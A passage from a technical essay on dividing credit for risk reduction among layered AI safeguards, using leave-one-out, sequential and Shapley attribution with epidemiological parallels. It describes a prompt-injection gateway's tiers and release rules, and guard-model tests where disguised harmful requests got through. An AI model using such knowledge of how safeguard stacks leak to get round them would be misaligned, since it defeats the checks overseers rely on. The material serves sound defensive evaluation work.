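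Vrbanić and colleagues derive a ceiling on risk achievement worth from the component's own failure rate. If a component fails one time in ten, the present risk already includes those failures, so it is at least a tenth of the risk without the component. The ratio therefore can't exceed 10, or in general 1 divided by the failure probability. The two independent barriers, which fail 10% and 20% of the time, are both at their ceilings of 10 and 5. A very high score requires a layer that is reliable and has little backup.

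A score can also rise while risk falls. In one of their examples, a system depends entirely on a component that fails 10% of the time, and the operator wants to halve the risk. Adding a backup that fails half the time does this and leaves the component's risk achievement worth at 10. Improving the component until it fails only 5% of the time also halves the risk, but doubles the score to 20. The two systems are equally safe if the failure estimates hold, but the second depends far more on a single estimate. By the same logic, when a developer improves one classifier and its leave-one-out credit rises, the increase partly reflects a better classifier and partly the stack's greater reliance on it.

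Removal credits do not show which layer to improve. Making either of the independent barriers perfect would remove the same 2 units of remaining risk, although their removal credits are 18 and 8. Vesely and colleagues had a separate measure for improvements, risk reduction worth, which compares the present risk with the risk if the component never failed. Engelbrecht-Wiggans and Strip (1981) made a similar distinction in *On the Relation of Various Reliability Measures to Each Other*. They thought the effect of repairing failed components would be useful to someone choosing upgrades, while the effect of breaking working ones might interest someone planning to sabotage the system.

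### What "removed" means

So far, removing a layer has meant letting through everything it would have stopped. Software doesn't have to work that way. If every reply has to pass the classifier and the classifier goes down, the system could send replies unchecked or send none at all. With the independent barriers, sending replies unchecked raises the risk from 2 units to 20, so the classifier's credit is 18. Sending none lowers the risk to zero, so its credit is −2, but then nobody can use the service.

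A test can also leave the layer running but have the system ignore its results. Zhou and colleagues tried this with their input check, which kept recording rejections but no longer stopped anything. On 200 harmful requests, the share that the system intercepted fell from 81.5% to 54.0%. The lost 27.5 points depended on both detecting the request and being able to act on the detection, as in the prerequisite pair, so a test that disabled either one would credit it with all 27.5 points.

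Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026), in *Deletion Is Not Substitution*, examined the problem in much more detail. They studied BARBICAN, a gateway built by their own research group, which sits between a language model and the outside tools it calls and tries to block prompts that carry injected instructions. It has four tiers:

- A set of fixed patterns catches known forms of attack.
- A semantic layer scores how close each prompt's meaning is to known categories of attack.
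- A calibrator sets two thresholds, one for review and one for blocking.
- An arbitrator, which is a small neural classifier, judges the prompts that fall between the thresholds.

The gateway is fail-closed, meaning it blocks any prompt still unresolved at the end. On a benchmark of 25,000 prompts, half of them malicious, it sent 7,453 to the arbitrator. Nearly 97% of these were attacks, because most of the harmless prompts never reached the arbitrator. The arbitrator labelled 1,342 of them benign, but a prompt must also satisfy separate release rules before the gateway lets it through. The gateway let through only 12, all of them attacks.

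Ablation means disabling or altering part of a system to find out what that part contributes. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş distinguish four operations called ablation. *Deletion* switches a stage off, so its prompts must go elsewhere. *Substitution* keeps the stage but replaces every verdict with the same answer. *Repair* corrects a fault in the stage, and *transplant* puts a different classifier in its position.

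| What happens to the arbitrator | Decisions changed | Effect |
|---|---:|---|
| Deleted; its prompts count as allowed | 674 | 673 more attacks get through, one fewer false alarm |
| Deleted; its prompts stay unresolved | 135 | All 135 prompts are attacks |
| Deleted; the gateway's own fallback treats its prompts as malicious | 12 | 12 more attacks blocked |
| Verdict fixed at "malicious" | 12 | 12 more attacks blocked |
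| Verdict fixed at "benign" | 140 | 140 more attacks get through |

The first three rows are all leave-one-out tests of the same layer on the same benchmark, yet the largest figure is 56 times the size of the smallest. Measured by attacks blocked, the arbitrator's credit even changes sign, from 673 in the first row to −12 in the third.

Most of the 674 has little to do with the arbitrator's judgement. Once the gateway counted the arbitrator's prompts as allowed, the fail-closed rule, which blocks unresolved prompts, no longer applied to them. A later step that rechecks allowed prompts blocked 6,767 of the 7,453, and the rest got through. The fail-closed rule had been stopping most of the attacks that now got through, whatever label the arbitrator gave them, but an ordinary ablation table would credit the loss to the neural classifier.

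### How much a verdict can change

Fixing the verdict leaves the routing and the rules alone, so it isolates the effect of the arbitrator's answers. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş use it to derive a limit on what any classifier could achieve in this position:

1. The arbitrator never receives the other 17,547 prompts and has no effect on them.
2. If it labels a prompt malicious, the gateway blocks the prompt.
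3. If it labels a prompt benign, the gateway releases the prompt only if the release rules allow it, and otherwise blocks it anyway.
4. Two classifiers can therefore produce different outcomes only on prompts that the rules would release after a benign label. There are 152 of these, the 12 that already get through and the 140 more that get through when every label is "benign".

The limit on improvement is even tighter. A fixed verdict of "malicious" blocks all 7,453 prompts, and a real classifier can differ from it only by releasing some of the 152. Releasing a prompt adds a correct decision only if the prompt is harmless, since releasing an attack is a mistake. The most any classifier could gain is therefore the number of harmless prompts among the 152. That number is zero here, so even a perfect classifier could do no better than the fixed verdict.

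The argument requires that the release rules use only the verdict's label, that decisions on other prompts not depend on the arbitrator, and that the gateway carry nothing over from one prompt to the next. BARBICAN does have one rule that carries over a user's record, but that rule affected at most one decision in the tests of the arbitrator. Deletion can exceed the limit of 152 because it changes how the gateway handles the prompts as well as how the arbitrator labels them.

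Two further experiments support this. The arbitrator had a wrong setting that garbled the text before the classifier read it. On the benchmark, it gave a random attack a higher score than a random harmless prompt only 39% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Correcting the setting raised this to 86%, but the gateway then released 53 attacks instead of 12. The repaired classifier used the label "benign" about twice as often, and 93% of those labels were wrong because almost everything it received was an attack.

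Next they replaced the arbitrator with Prompt Guard 2, a much stronger public classifier. It correctly labelled 202 of the harmless prompts as benign, compared with 13 for the original, but the gateway released none of them. The swap changed only 16 of 25,000 decisions. When they put the same classifier in the semantic layer, where its scores determine which prompts go to review, it changed 1,015 decisions, caught slightly more attacks and raised fewer false alarms. A leave-one-out figure for either position would be a poor guide to the quality of the classifier in that position.

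The limit can move when somebody changes another layer. With Prompt Guard 2 already in the semantic layer, adding it as arbitrator too changed another 777 decisions, 724 of them for the worse, because the new semantic scores satisfied a release rule that had never applied before. The limit moved further when the group removed benchmark entries from the gateway's memory of known attacks. Before that, the arbitrator received 18,830 prompts, and the rules would have released 3,309 harmless ones if it had labelled them benign. Afterwards that figure was zero, so a change elsewhere in the gateway had left the arbitrator unable to improve the results.

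### Where the two methods agree

To see whether this was specific to BARBICAN, Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş simulated a second system from public classifiers. One classifier settled the clear cases and passed 3,541 uncertain prompts to another, Llama Guard 3. About 48% of these were attacks, and the release rule could let through 1,231 harmless prompts. Llama Guard 3 was useful here, getting 519 more decisions right than the better of the two fixed verdicts. Deleting it changed 2,253 decisions if its prompts were then allowed and 1,288 if they were blocked, while fixing its verdict at "benign" changed 721. The largest of these three counts is about three times the smallest, compared with a factor of fifty for BARBICAN.

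They also show a problem with crediting such a layer in units of risk. The simulated system caught 91.0% of attacks with the classifier running and 92.2% when it blocked all the uncertain prompts instead, so by that measure the classifier's credit is negative. But the share of harmless prompts that the system blocked also rose, from 11.9% to 20.9%. In a fail-closed system, a classifier that handles uncertain prompts is useful because it lets harmless ones through, and v(S) doesn't count that benefit.

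The agreement disappeared when different prompts went to the second classifier. Once at least 97% of the prompts it received were attacks, no classifier could have gained more than 80 correct decisions in 3,000. The release rule also mattered. When it could release only a tenth of the prompts, deletion that allowed the prompts through changed over nine times as many decisions as substitution did. When it could release all of them, deletion changed between a quarter and two thirds as many decisions as substitution. So deletion can either overstate or understate the influence of a layer's verdicts.

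Testing with fixed verdicts is also useful for finding faults. In the simulation, Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş deliberately broke the release rule so that benign verdicts had no effect. A check based on fixed verdicts detected the fault in all 42 arrangements. A check for worse overall decisions detected it in 20, and a check on the classifier's accuracy detected it in none, because the classifier was working normally. The accuracy check was the best of the three at detecting faults inside the classifier.

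Reports on layered defences usually give readers no way to tell which situation they are looking at. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş looked at 19 defences against prompt injection. For 16 of these, developers measured what components contributed by removing or isolating them. Only one fully stated what deletion did with the missing stage's traffic. None reported what share of the traffic reaching a later stage was malicious, and none tried a fixed verdict. Some of the 16 had their layers tested alone or added one after another, so not all are examples of leave-one-out credit. The 19 defences are also a convenience sample, not a systematic review. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş recommend that developers report the make-up of the traffic, say how they switched the stage off, and run both fixed verdicts alongside every deletion, which takes two more runs.

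The detailed measurements come from one system, BARBICAN, which its own developers chose, altered and tested. Their generator wrote about four fifths of the benchmark prompts, and BARBICAN caught only 31% of attacks on an independent set, against 81% on the benchmark. The developers published the records of every run and found a similar limit on what a verdict can change in SafeHarness, another group's defence. In SafeHarness, a pattern match flags a prompt before a language model examines it, so the model's verdict can't remove the flag, although the model can still rewrite the text passed to the agent. The factor of 56 was measured on BARBICAN and may be unusually large, but the limit follows from the routing and release rules alone and applies to any stack that meets the three conditions.

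## Crediting layers in the order they are added

Leave-one-out credits don't add up to the total because each test starts again from the full stack. A developer can avoid this by starting with no layers and adding them one at a time, crediting each with the further risk it removes. If the layers in the set S are already on, the incremental credit of layer *i* is

v(S with *i*) − v(S).

The first layer added gets its first-in credit, because S is empty, and the last gets its leave-one-out credit, because S contains all the other layers.

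Along any one order, these credits sum to the total. If a developer adds three layers in the order A, B, C, the credits are:

- v(A) − v(∅) for A
- v(A and B) − v(A) for B
- v(A, B and C) − v(A and B) for C

In the sum of the credits, v(A) and v(A and B) each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. This leaves v(A, B and C) − v(∅), where v(∅) is zero. The terms cancel in every stack and every order, however the layers work. But the method needs a risk estimate for the model with no protection, which leave-one-out credit never uses.

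| Standard case | A first, then B | B first, then A | Total |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Independent barriers | A 90, B 8 | B 80, A 18 | 98 |
| Duplicates | A 90, B 0 | B 90, A 0 | 90 |
| Prerequisite pair | A 0, B 90 | B 0, A 90 | 90 |

The totals are now right, but the split depends heavily on the order. If two classifiers are identical, the one added first gets all the credit. In the prerequisite pair, the layer added last has the advantage. *Decomposition scheme matters more than you may think* (2021) gives the example of instant coffee, which needs both powder and water. Whichever ingredient is added second gets the credit for the drink.

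The same thing happens with the two checks that Zhou and colleagues tested. The input check gets credit for all 16.25 percentage points if it is added first, but only 6.5 if it is added after the output check.

### When the order makes no difference

With two layers, A's credit for being added second minus its credit for being added first is v(A and B) − v(B) − v(A), which is the point interaction. Each layer therefore gets the same credit in both orders only if the interaction is zero.

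The same holds for any number of layers, and the proof is short:

1. Suppose each layer gets the same credit in every order. Every layer goes first in some order, so its credit must be its first-in credit. Now take any set S and add its members before the rest. Their credits sum to v(S), so v(S) is the sum of its members' first-in credits, which means that they don't interact.
2. Suppose instead that v(S) is always the sum of its members' first-in credits. Adding layer *i* then raises the sum by v(*i*), whatever S contains, so the order makes no difference.

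*A Mathematical Theory of Ranking* (2026) proves that, for quantities that vary continuously, each factor's credit is the same along every path exactly when the whole is a sum of separate terms, one per factor.

The proof works on any scale where credits add. It also covers reduction factors, which multiply, because their logarithms add. On the factor scale, a layer's incremental credit is the risk before adding it divided by the risk after. The independent barriers meet the condition on this scale because their factors are 10 and 5 in either order, but they miss it by 72 units on the points scale.

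When layers stop entirely different attacks, their order changes the factor by which each layer cuts risk, but not the number of units it removes. In the earlier example, the biology classifier removes 50 units and the cybersecurity classifier removes 40 in either order. But the cybersecurity classifier cuts risk by a factor of 1.67 if it goes first, from 100 units to 60, and by a factor of 5 if it goes second, from 50 units to 10. For duplicates and the prerequisite pair, the order changes both the units removed and the factor.

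Real layers can come close to meeting the condition. In Yang's test of gates for AI agents, the fixed rules cut the share of missed actions by a factor of 7.5 when they came first and 8.1 when they followed an AI judge. Measured in percentage points, the rules' credit was 86.6 when they came first and 9.2 when they followed the judge.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) models how access to AI changes the expected losses from nine kinds of cyberattack. It divides the change among four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes, the chance of success and the damage. Because the model multiplies these factors by design, each one's credit on a logarithmic scale is the logarithm of its own increase, whatever order they are taken in. Using the same method for safeguards would require testing whether their reductions really multiply.

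Logarithmic credits are also hard to convert back into amounts of harm removed. The classifier accounts for 59% of the logarithm of the total factor and access controls for 41%. Dividing the 98 units removed in these proportions credits the classifier with about 58 units and access controls with about 40, but neither layer removes its credited amount in either order.

### Sequential attributable fractions

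Epidemiologists have worked on this problem for decades. Removing a risk factor corresponds to adding a safeguard, and the factor's attributable fraction is the share of disease cases that would not occur if nobody had it. *Biostatistics and epidemiology* (Benichou, 2007) gives an example with two exposures, each of which makes a disease nine times as likely. The population is split equally among people with both exposures, only the first, only the second, and neither. Removing either exposure prevents 80% of cases, while removing both prevents 96%. The two removals again act as independent barriers, because each divides the number of cases by 5 and together they divide it by 25.

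In 1995 Eide and Gefeller proposed removing the factors in a stated order and crediting each with the additional share of cases its removal prevents. They called this share the factor's sequential attributable fraction. In Benichou's example, whichever exposure is removed first is credited with 80% of cases, and the other with 16%.

Benichou also applies the method to a French study of oesophageal cancer, with 200 patients and 775 people without the disease. If heavy drinking goes first, it gets credit for 70.9% of cases and heavy smoking gets 15.3%. If smoking goes first, it gets 32.4% and drinking gets 53.8%. The total is 86.2% in both orders. Smoking's share about doubles when it goes first, but drinking has the larger share either way.

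With more factors, the ranking can change too. In *An illustration of and programs estimating attributable fractions in large scale surveys*, Rückinger, von Kries and Toschke (2009) used data from a 2005–2006 US health survey on 2,217 people aged 40 or over, 279 of whom said a doctor had told them they had coronary heart disease, angina or a heart attack. They fitted a statistical model to predict each person's probability of disease from seven risk factors. To remove a factor, they marked everyone as not having it, recalculated the probabilities and counted the cases the model still predicted. They then removed the next factor from the altered data. The seven factors can be removed in 5,040 different orders, and the table shows two of them, one the reverse of the other.

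| Risk factor | Share of cases, removing from the top down | Share of cases, removing from the bottom up |
|---|---:|---:|
| Age 60 or over | 54.0% | 13.3% |
| Male sex | 10.5% | 6.6% |
| High blood pressure | 11.9% | 15.3% |
| High total cholesterol | 5.5% | 12.7% |
| Low HDL ("good") cholesterol | 3.2% | 10.6% |
| Smoking | 3.9% | 20.8% |
| Diabetes | 1.3% | 11.0% |
| Sum | 90.3% | 90.3% |

Smoking has the fifth-largest share in one order and the largest in the other. A health ministry could use the same survey and model to argue either that smoking hardly matters or that it matters most. The order that starts with age also attributes more than half the cases to age, which no health programme can change.

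A risk factor can get more credit when it is removed later. High blood pressure gets 11.9% when it is removed third and 15.3% when it is removed fifth, because in the second order age has not yet been removed and more cases are left to prevent. A safeguard's credit likewise depends on which layers came before it, not just on how many. Rückinger and colleagues recommend averaging the credit over all possible orders, which is the idea behind the Shapley value.

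### What removing a factor means

A survey taken at one time can't show that removing a factor would have prevented the cases attributed to it. Ferguson, O’Connell and O’Donnell (2020), in *Revisiting sequential attributable fractions*, therefore define the fraction by comparing hypothetical populations. For factor *j*, after removing the factors in S, it is

[P(disease without S) − P(disease without S and *j*)] ÷ P(disease now).

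"Without S" means that the factors in S were never present, not that they were removed partway through people's lives. The numerator is an incremental credit in the same sense as for safeguards. The denominator is always today's risk, so the intermediate terms still cancel when the fractions are added, and the total equals the joint fraction whatever the order.

Ferguson and colleagues give two reasons why removing one risk factor changes how much credit the next one gets. Suppose a programme improves people's diets and then treats high blood pressure. The better diets prevent some of the disease before treatment begins, and they also lower some people's blood pressure, which leaves less high blood pressure to treat. The usual calculations, including the one Rückinger and colleagues used, account for the prevented cases but not for the change in blood pressure.

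Ferguson and colleagues compared the two approaches on ten risk factors for stroke, using data from 32 countries. When physical inactivity came first, it received a larger fraction if they counted its effects through blood pressure, blood fats and waist size as well as its direct effect. This result depends on their diagram of which factors cause which, and they call such diagrams rough approximations at best.

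The same mistake is possible with safeguards. Testing each configuration as a whole to measure v(S) captures any effect one layer has on another, but calculating v(S) from separately measured miss rates leaves those effects out. An identity check that leads the system to apply stricter settings to some accounts would then get no credit for the attacks those settings stop.

The order can also make too little difference to be worth arguing about. Ferguson and O'Connell (2024), in *Estimating and displaying population attributable fractions using the R package*, analyze a simulated version of the stroke data. Removing smoking alone prevents 11.3% of strokes, removing high blood pressure alone prevents 26.9%, and removing both prevents 37.5%. Smoking's credit is therefore 11.3% if it is removed first and 10.6% if it is removed second.

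### When one factor acts through another

When one factor causes another, the causal chain suggests an order for crediting them. In *Partitioning the population attributable fraction for a sequential chain of effects*, Mason and Tu (2008) use the example of smoking in pregnancy, which makes low birthweight more likely. Low birthweight in turn makes mild intellectual disability more likely. They credit smoking first with its whole effect on disability, including the part that acts through birthweight. Low birthweight then gets credit only for the part of its effect that smoking did not cause.

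In one of Mason and Tu's invented datasets, factor A makes factor B 1.2 times as likely. They credit A with 26.67% of cases. Before crediting B, they adjust the data to show how common B would be if A had no influence on it, and they then credit B with 18.33%. The two shares add up to the joint fraction of 45%.

Mason and Tu also object to giving the whole remainder to whichever factor comes last, since part of it may belong to the combination. In another example, with two unrelated factors, the separate credits add up to 33.33%, while the joint fraction is 52.38%. They report the remaining 19.05%, or 8 of 42 cases, as an interaction. Under the same rule, the prerequisite pair would get 0 for detection, 0 for the power to ban, and 90 for having both. That describes the pair better than either order does, but it doesn't divide the 90 units between the two layers.

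The order that a causal chain justifies depends on the question. Crediting smoking first suits someone who wants to know how much disability starts with smoking, but a doctor with a treatment that prevents low birthweight, whatever its cause, needs to credit low birthweight first. Mason and Tu say that their procedure doesn't prove causation and that the results change with the order the model assumes.

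For safeguards, the nearest equivalent is OpenAI's practice of applying a stricter refusal boundary to accounts it rates as higher risk. The rating triggers the stricter boundary, so it makes sense to credit the rating with what the boundary stops. But if OpenAI were considering applying the strict boundary to everyone, it would need to credit the boundary first and then ask what the rating adds. Detection and bans, the prerequisite pair, are different. Detection comes before a ban but doesn't create the power to ban, so the order of events gives no reason to credit either one first.

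### Reasons for choosing an order

*Axiomatic characterization of pointwise Shapley decompositions* (2023) points out that there is no theoretical reason to prefer any particular order, so a reason for choosing one has to come from the situation. For Benichou, which orders are meaningful depends on how a prevention programme could actually proceed. Similarly, if the safeguards in S will be in place when somebody decides whether to add layer *i*, the incremental credit of *i* after S measures what that decision would change. Otherwise the order is a convention, and when layers overlap, whichever is counted first gets more of the credit.

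*Position in the pipeline* is the easiest order to use, because the system's logs already record which layer stopped each request. Suppose access controls and the classifier are independent barriers, and access controls run first. The logs would credit access controls with stopping 80 units of risk and the classifier with 18. If the developer could swap them, the classifier would be credited with 90 and access controls with 8, although the stack would be equally safe. These counts are useful for deciding how much traffic each stage has to handle, but they don't show what would have got through without that stage.

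*0%, 45%, or 99%* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) measured that difference. The study put a guard model in front of two open-weight models and sent each of them 100 harmful requests, disguised in one of two ways. The guard blocked 28 to 30 requests, and the models then refused 34 to 44 of those it let through, so the guard produced 41% to 45% of the refusals. But adding the guard cut attack success by only 9 to 20 percentage points, and the drop was not statistically significant in one of the four pairings of model and disguise. In the pairing with the smallest drop, the guard blocked 28 requests but successful attacks fell only from 57 to 48, so most of the requests it blocked would probably have failed anyway.

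The guard receives each request before the model does, but this comparison treats it as the last layer added because the models already had their refusal training. Crediting the guard first would require the same models without that training. Zhang and colleagues say that the guard's share measures its part in the refusals a system produces, not in the harm it prevents. The share also varied with the test, falling to zero when the request arrived in a form the guard could not read and rising to 99% when the evaluators gave the guard the undisguised request, which no real defender would have.

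Logs are even less informative when a layer passes requests on instead of blocking them. Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* describes a system in which one classifier screens every exchange and sends the suspicious ones to a second, which is more accurate but more expensive. The first classifier refuses nothing, so counting refusals would give it no credit. Yet if it stopped flagging exchanges, the second would have nothing to examine, and the two would behave like a prerequisite pair. If the second examined every exchange instead, the first might add no protection and only save money.

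The order in which layers were added reflects decisions people made at the time. If a company has one classifier and adds a duplicate, the duplicate removes no further risk, and the company would be right to say so in its review of the purchase. But it would be wrong to conclude that the older classifier is better, since the two are identical. Banks also have to choose an order when they explain why a new loss forecast differs from the last one by changing the inputs one at a time. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) notes that the steps add up exactly to the difference, but that a different order can give materially different amounts to each input.

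Crediting layers by date also requires holding the threat constant. If a developer compares risk before and after each layer was added, the difference will include changes in the attackers and in the model's abilities as well as the effect of the new layer.

*Cheapest first* suits a developer who is working through a list of layers until the money runs out, because each credit shows what the next purchase adds. The order can also change which layers get installed. If the stack is already finished, this method makes each layer's credit depend on prices. If access controls are cheaper, they get 80 units and the classifier gets 18. If the classifier later becomes cheaper, it gets 90 and access controls get 8, even though neither works any differently.

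Mason and Tu report that Eide and Gefeller suggested the order *most effective first*. In the study they cite, smoking accounts for 41.2% of chronic cough, and smoking and dust at work together account for 51.2%, so dust gets the remaining 10.0%. This order is sensible for a health service that can tackle only one problem at a time and wants the largest gain first. But as a rule for dividing credit, it gives the overlap to the factor that already had the largest figure. It also doesn't set an order when layers tie. Duplicates tie at 90 and the prerequisite pair ties at 0, so in both cases something else has to decide which layer gets all 90 units.

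## Averaging over all orders: the Shapley value

If there is no reason to prefer one order over the others, a developer can calculate each layer's credit in every order and take the average. Lloyd Shapley introduced this average in 1953 for cooperative games, in which players gain something together and must divide it. In *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (1967), he described it as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". For safeguards, the players are layers and a coalition is a configuration.

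The independent barriers have only two orders:

| Order | Credit for the classifier | Credit for access controls | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Classifier first | 90 | 98 − 90 = 8 | 98 |
| Access controls first | 98 − 80 = 18 | 80 | 98 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 54 | 44 | 98 |

With two layers, the Shapley value is halfway between first-in credit and leave-one-out credit. With *n* layers there are n! orders, which is n × (n − 1) × … × 1. Many of them put the same set S ahead of layer *i*, so the average simplifies to a sum over sets:

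φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n!] × [v(S with *i*) − v(S)].

The sum covers every set S that leaves out *i*, and |S| is the number of layers in S. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the layers in S come before *i*. With three layers A, B and C, the weights for A are 1/3 when A comes first, 1/6 when it follows only B, 1/6 when it follows only C, and 1/3 when it comes last.

First and last place always have the largest weights, as *Sharpening Shapley Allocation* (2025) points out in a study of how banks can divide their financial risk. In a stack of seven layers, first-in credit and leave-one-out credit each have a weight of 1/7, and the other 62 possible sets of earlier layers share the remaining 5/7.

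A layer's Shapley value can fall even though the layer works as well as before. Suppose the developer improves the access controls until they stop 90% of the risk instead of 80%. The classifier still removes 90 units if it comes first, but only 9 if it comes second, so its credit drops from 54 to 49.5. *An Anchor-and-Propagate Scheme for Certified O(n²) Computation of Shapley Vectors* (Wei and Wei, 2025) gives a similar example from network security, dividing among three devices the probability that an attacker compromises at least one of them. When a new vulnerability makes the database server easier to compromise, a sensor's share falls from 0.106 to 0.097, although the sensor is as vulnerable as before.

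### Four conditions that allow only one answer

Shapley proved that his average is the only rule that meets four conditions, or axioms, for every possible table of v(S). Colini-Baldeschi, Scarsini and Vaccari (2018), in *Variance Allocation and Shapley Value*, list them in general form. For safeguards they are:

- *Efficiency.* The credits add up to the risk that the full stack removes.
- *Symmetry.* If two layers add the same amount to every set of the other layers, they get the same credit.
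- *Dummy.* A layer that adds nothing to any set gets no credit.
- *Additivity.* If a table is the sum of two others, such as one for biological harm and one for cyberattacks, each layer's credit is the sum of its credits for the two.

The reason only one rule survives takes three steps:

1. Start with a very simple stack, which removes nothing until every layer in some group T is on and then removes *c* units. Layers outside T add nothing, so the dummy axiom gives them zero. The layers in T are interchangeable, so by symmetry they get equal credit, and efficiency makes those credits sum to *c*. As *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes, this fixes each share at 1/|T| of the total.
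2. Any table is a sum of simple ones like this, with one for each group of layers. The amount for a group is whatever it removes minus the amounts for all the smaller groups inside it. For a pair, that is the point interaction. The amount can be negative, and step 1 works in the same way if it is.
3. Additivity then requires each layer's credit to be the sum of its shares in the simple tables, which leaves nothing to choose.

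Only one rule meets all four conditions, and it is the average over all orders. Whether a safety analyst should use this rule depends on whether there is reason to accept the conditions.

The efficiency axiom matters when dividing a total, for example in a report that explains where a 98-unit reduction came from. Someone deciding whether to remove a layer doesn't need it and can use leave-one-out credit, which fails the axiom. Averages that weight the configurations differently from the Shapley value always meet the dummy and additivity axioms, but in general they fail efficiency and symmetry, according to *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026).

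The dummy axiom is the hardest to object to, but it applies to fewer layers than one might expect. A duplicate classifier has a leave-one-out credit of zero but is not a dummy, because it removes 90 units when the other classifier is off. A layer can also look like a dummy just because the test contained nothing it could stop.

The symmetry condition rules out crediting layers in one fixed order, which meets the other three conditions. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) uses such an order to refute an earlier claim that symmetry was redundant. In its example, three inputs produce a result only in combination. The Shapley value gives each input a third of the credit, while the fixed order gives all of it to whichever input comes last. An analyst with a good reason to use a particular order, such as knowing that some layers will stay in place whatever happens, therefore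 also has a good reason to reject symmetry.

Game theorists have doubted additivity more than the other axioms. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) quotes Osborne and Rubinstein's textbook, which calls it "mathematically convenient" and less innocent than the others. The objection is that the sum of two games often has no meaning, but with safeguards it usually does, because expected harms from different threats add up.

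In the earlier example with casual and determined attackers, the classifier alone removes 76 units against casual attackers, the access controls alone remove 80, and together they remove 80, so the Shapley values are 38 for the classifier and 42 for the access controls. Against determined attackers, only the classifier removes anything, and it gets 10. These add up to 48 for the classifier and 42 for the access controls, which match the values from the combined table. A developer can therefore report credits threat by threat, and they will add up to the overall credits. On the factor scale they won't, because the logarithm of a total isn't the sum of the logarithms of its parts.

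In *Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that the Shapley value is sometimes unreliable because it is linear (a slightly stronger form of additivity), which means that large changes to a table can leave every credit the same. They propose rules that drop linearity and keep the other axioms.

### Sharing overlaps and surpluses equally

The proof also gives a second way to calculate the Shapley value. Each layer gets its first-in credit, plus half of its interaction with each other layer, plus a third of the extra amount for each group of three that includes it, and so on. Game theorists call the amounts being split Harsanyi dividends, after the economist John Harsanyi.

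For the independent barriers, the point interaction is −72. Half of that is subtracted from each layer's credit, which leaves 90 − 36 = 54 for the classifier and 80 − 36 = 44 for access controls. The duplicates overlap by 90 units, so each loses 45. In the prerequisite pair, neither layer removes anything alone, so each gets only half of the surplus of 90.

The three methods differ only in how they treat the overlap. For the independent barriers, first-in credits count the 72 units of overlap twice, leave-one-out credits omit them, and the Shapley value counts them once, giving half to each layer. *Developments and applications of Shapley effects to reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis* (Il Idrissi, Chabridon and Iooss, 2021) describes the same problem in statistics. When two correlated inputs explain some of the same variation in a result, one common measure counts the shared part twice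 and another omits it. Averaging over orders splits it equally between the inputs. The paper uses this method to divide up the variability in whether a system fails, including in a model of river floods.

The portion of a credit that comes from these shared amounts varies widely. *CO-GRAFT* (2026) measured the benefit of training an AI search agent by letting the trained model take over each of the 16 possible combinations of four of the agent's roles. With one base model, Qwen2.5-3B, taking over the reasoning role alone raised accuracy by 18.8 points, close to that role's Shapley value of 20.6. With another, Llama-3.2-3B, taking over the same role alone raised accuracy by 0.1 points, but the role's Shapley value was 10.3. Of that, 5.7 points came from pairs of roles, mainly reasoning with decision-making, and 4.5 from groups of three and four. A reader who saw only the 10.3 might expect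 training the reasoning role alone to improve accuracy, when nearly all of the gain required training other roles too.

The equal split follows from the rule's symmetry, not from any measurement of what each layer did. Whether it is fair or true is a separate philosophical question.

### Different stacks with the same credits

Each layer in the duplicate pair and in the prerequisite pair gets a credit of 45. Removing one duplicate brings back no risk, while removing either prerequisite brings back all 90 units. A developer who had to cut one layer could not tell from the Shapley values which of these would happen.

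This follows from a general property. For any stack, define a second table, called the dual, by

v*(S) = v(N) − v(N without S).

The dual of a table gives, for each set of layers S, the risk that would return if the developer removed S from the full stack N. Taking the dual swaps each layer's first-in and leave-one-out credits. Since the Shapley value gives equal weight to an order and its reverse, it is the same for a table and its dual, a property that Wei and Wei use in their calculations. The prerequisite pair is the dual of the duplicates. The dual of the independent barriers is a pair of layers that remove 18 and 8 units alone but 98 together. These layers would get 54 and 44, the same as the barriers, even though they have a surplus of 72 units and the barriers have an overlap of 72.

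A layer may also have a large Shapley value only because other layers can't work without it. *SkillShapley* (2026), which divides credit among the steps of procedures that AI agents follow, warns that removing a middle step from an assembly-line procedure can make the whole procedure fail, so a high value may reflect "structural necessity rather than step usefulness". A log that passes flagged conversations to reviewers could get a high value for this reason. That would be a good reason to keep the log running, but it would not show that improving the log would remove more risk.

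### Counting one layer as two

The Shapley value also depends on what counts as a layer. Suppose two teams run one of the duplicate classifiers each, and each team gets 45 units of credit. If one team runs its classifier as two identical copies and lists them separately, the stack has three duplicates, which get 30 units each. That team then gets 60 units and the other gets 30, although the stack removes the same 90 units of risk as before.

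The same thing happens with layers that are not duplicates. The classifier in the independent barriers example lets through a tenth of the risk, as would two independent stages in sequence that each let through about 32%. If the developer counts these stages as separate layers, their combined credit is about 60 instead of 54, and the credit for access controls falls from 44 to about 38. On the factor scale, the credits of independent barriers don't depend on the order, so splitting a barrier doesn't change the total credit for its parts.

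Splitting a layer can also reduce its credit. Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues give an example in which any two of three players can achieve the full result and one alone achieves nothing. For safeguards, this could be a rule that bans an account when at least two of three monitors agree, with bans removing 90 units. If two of the monitors belong to one team and count as a single layer, that layer gets all 90 and the third monitor gets nothing, because the pair can trigger a ban without it. If the three monitors count separately, each gets 30, so the pair's total falls to 60.

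Guillermo Owen proposed a way to deal with this in 1977. The Owen value first puts the layers into groups, then averages only over the orders in which each group's members stay together. With the two copies in one group and the other team's classifier by itself, four of the six orders remain:

| Order | First copy | Second copy | Other team's classifier |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| First copy, second copy, other team | 90 | 0 | 0 |
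| Second copy, first copy, other team | 0 | 90 | 0 |
| Other team, first copy, second copy | 0 | 0 | 90 |
| Other team, second copy, first copy | 0 | 0 | 90 |
| Average (Owen value) | 22.5 | 22.5 | 45 |

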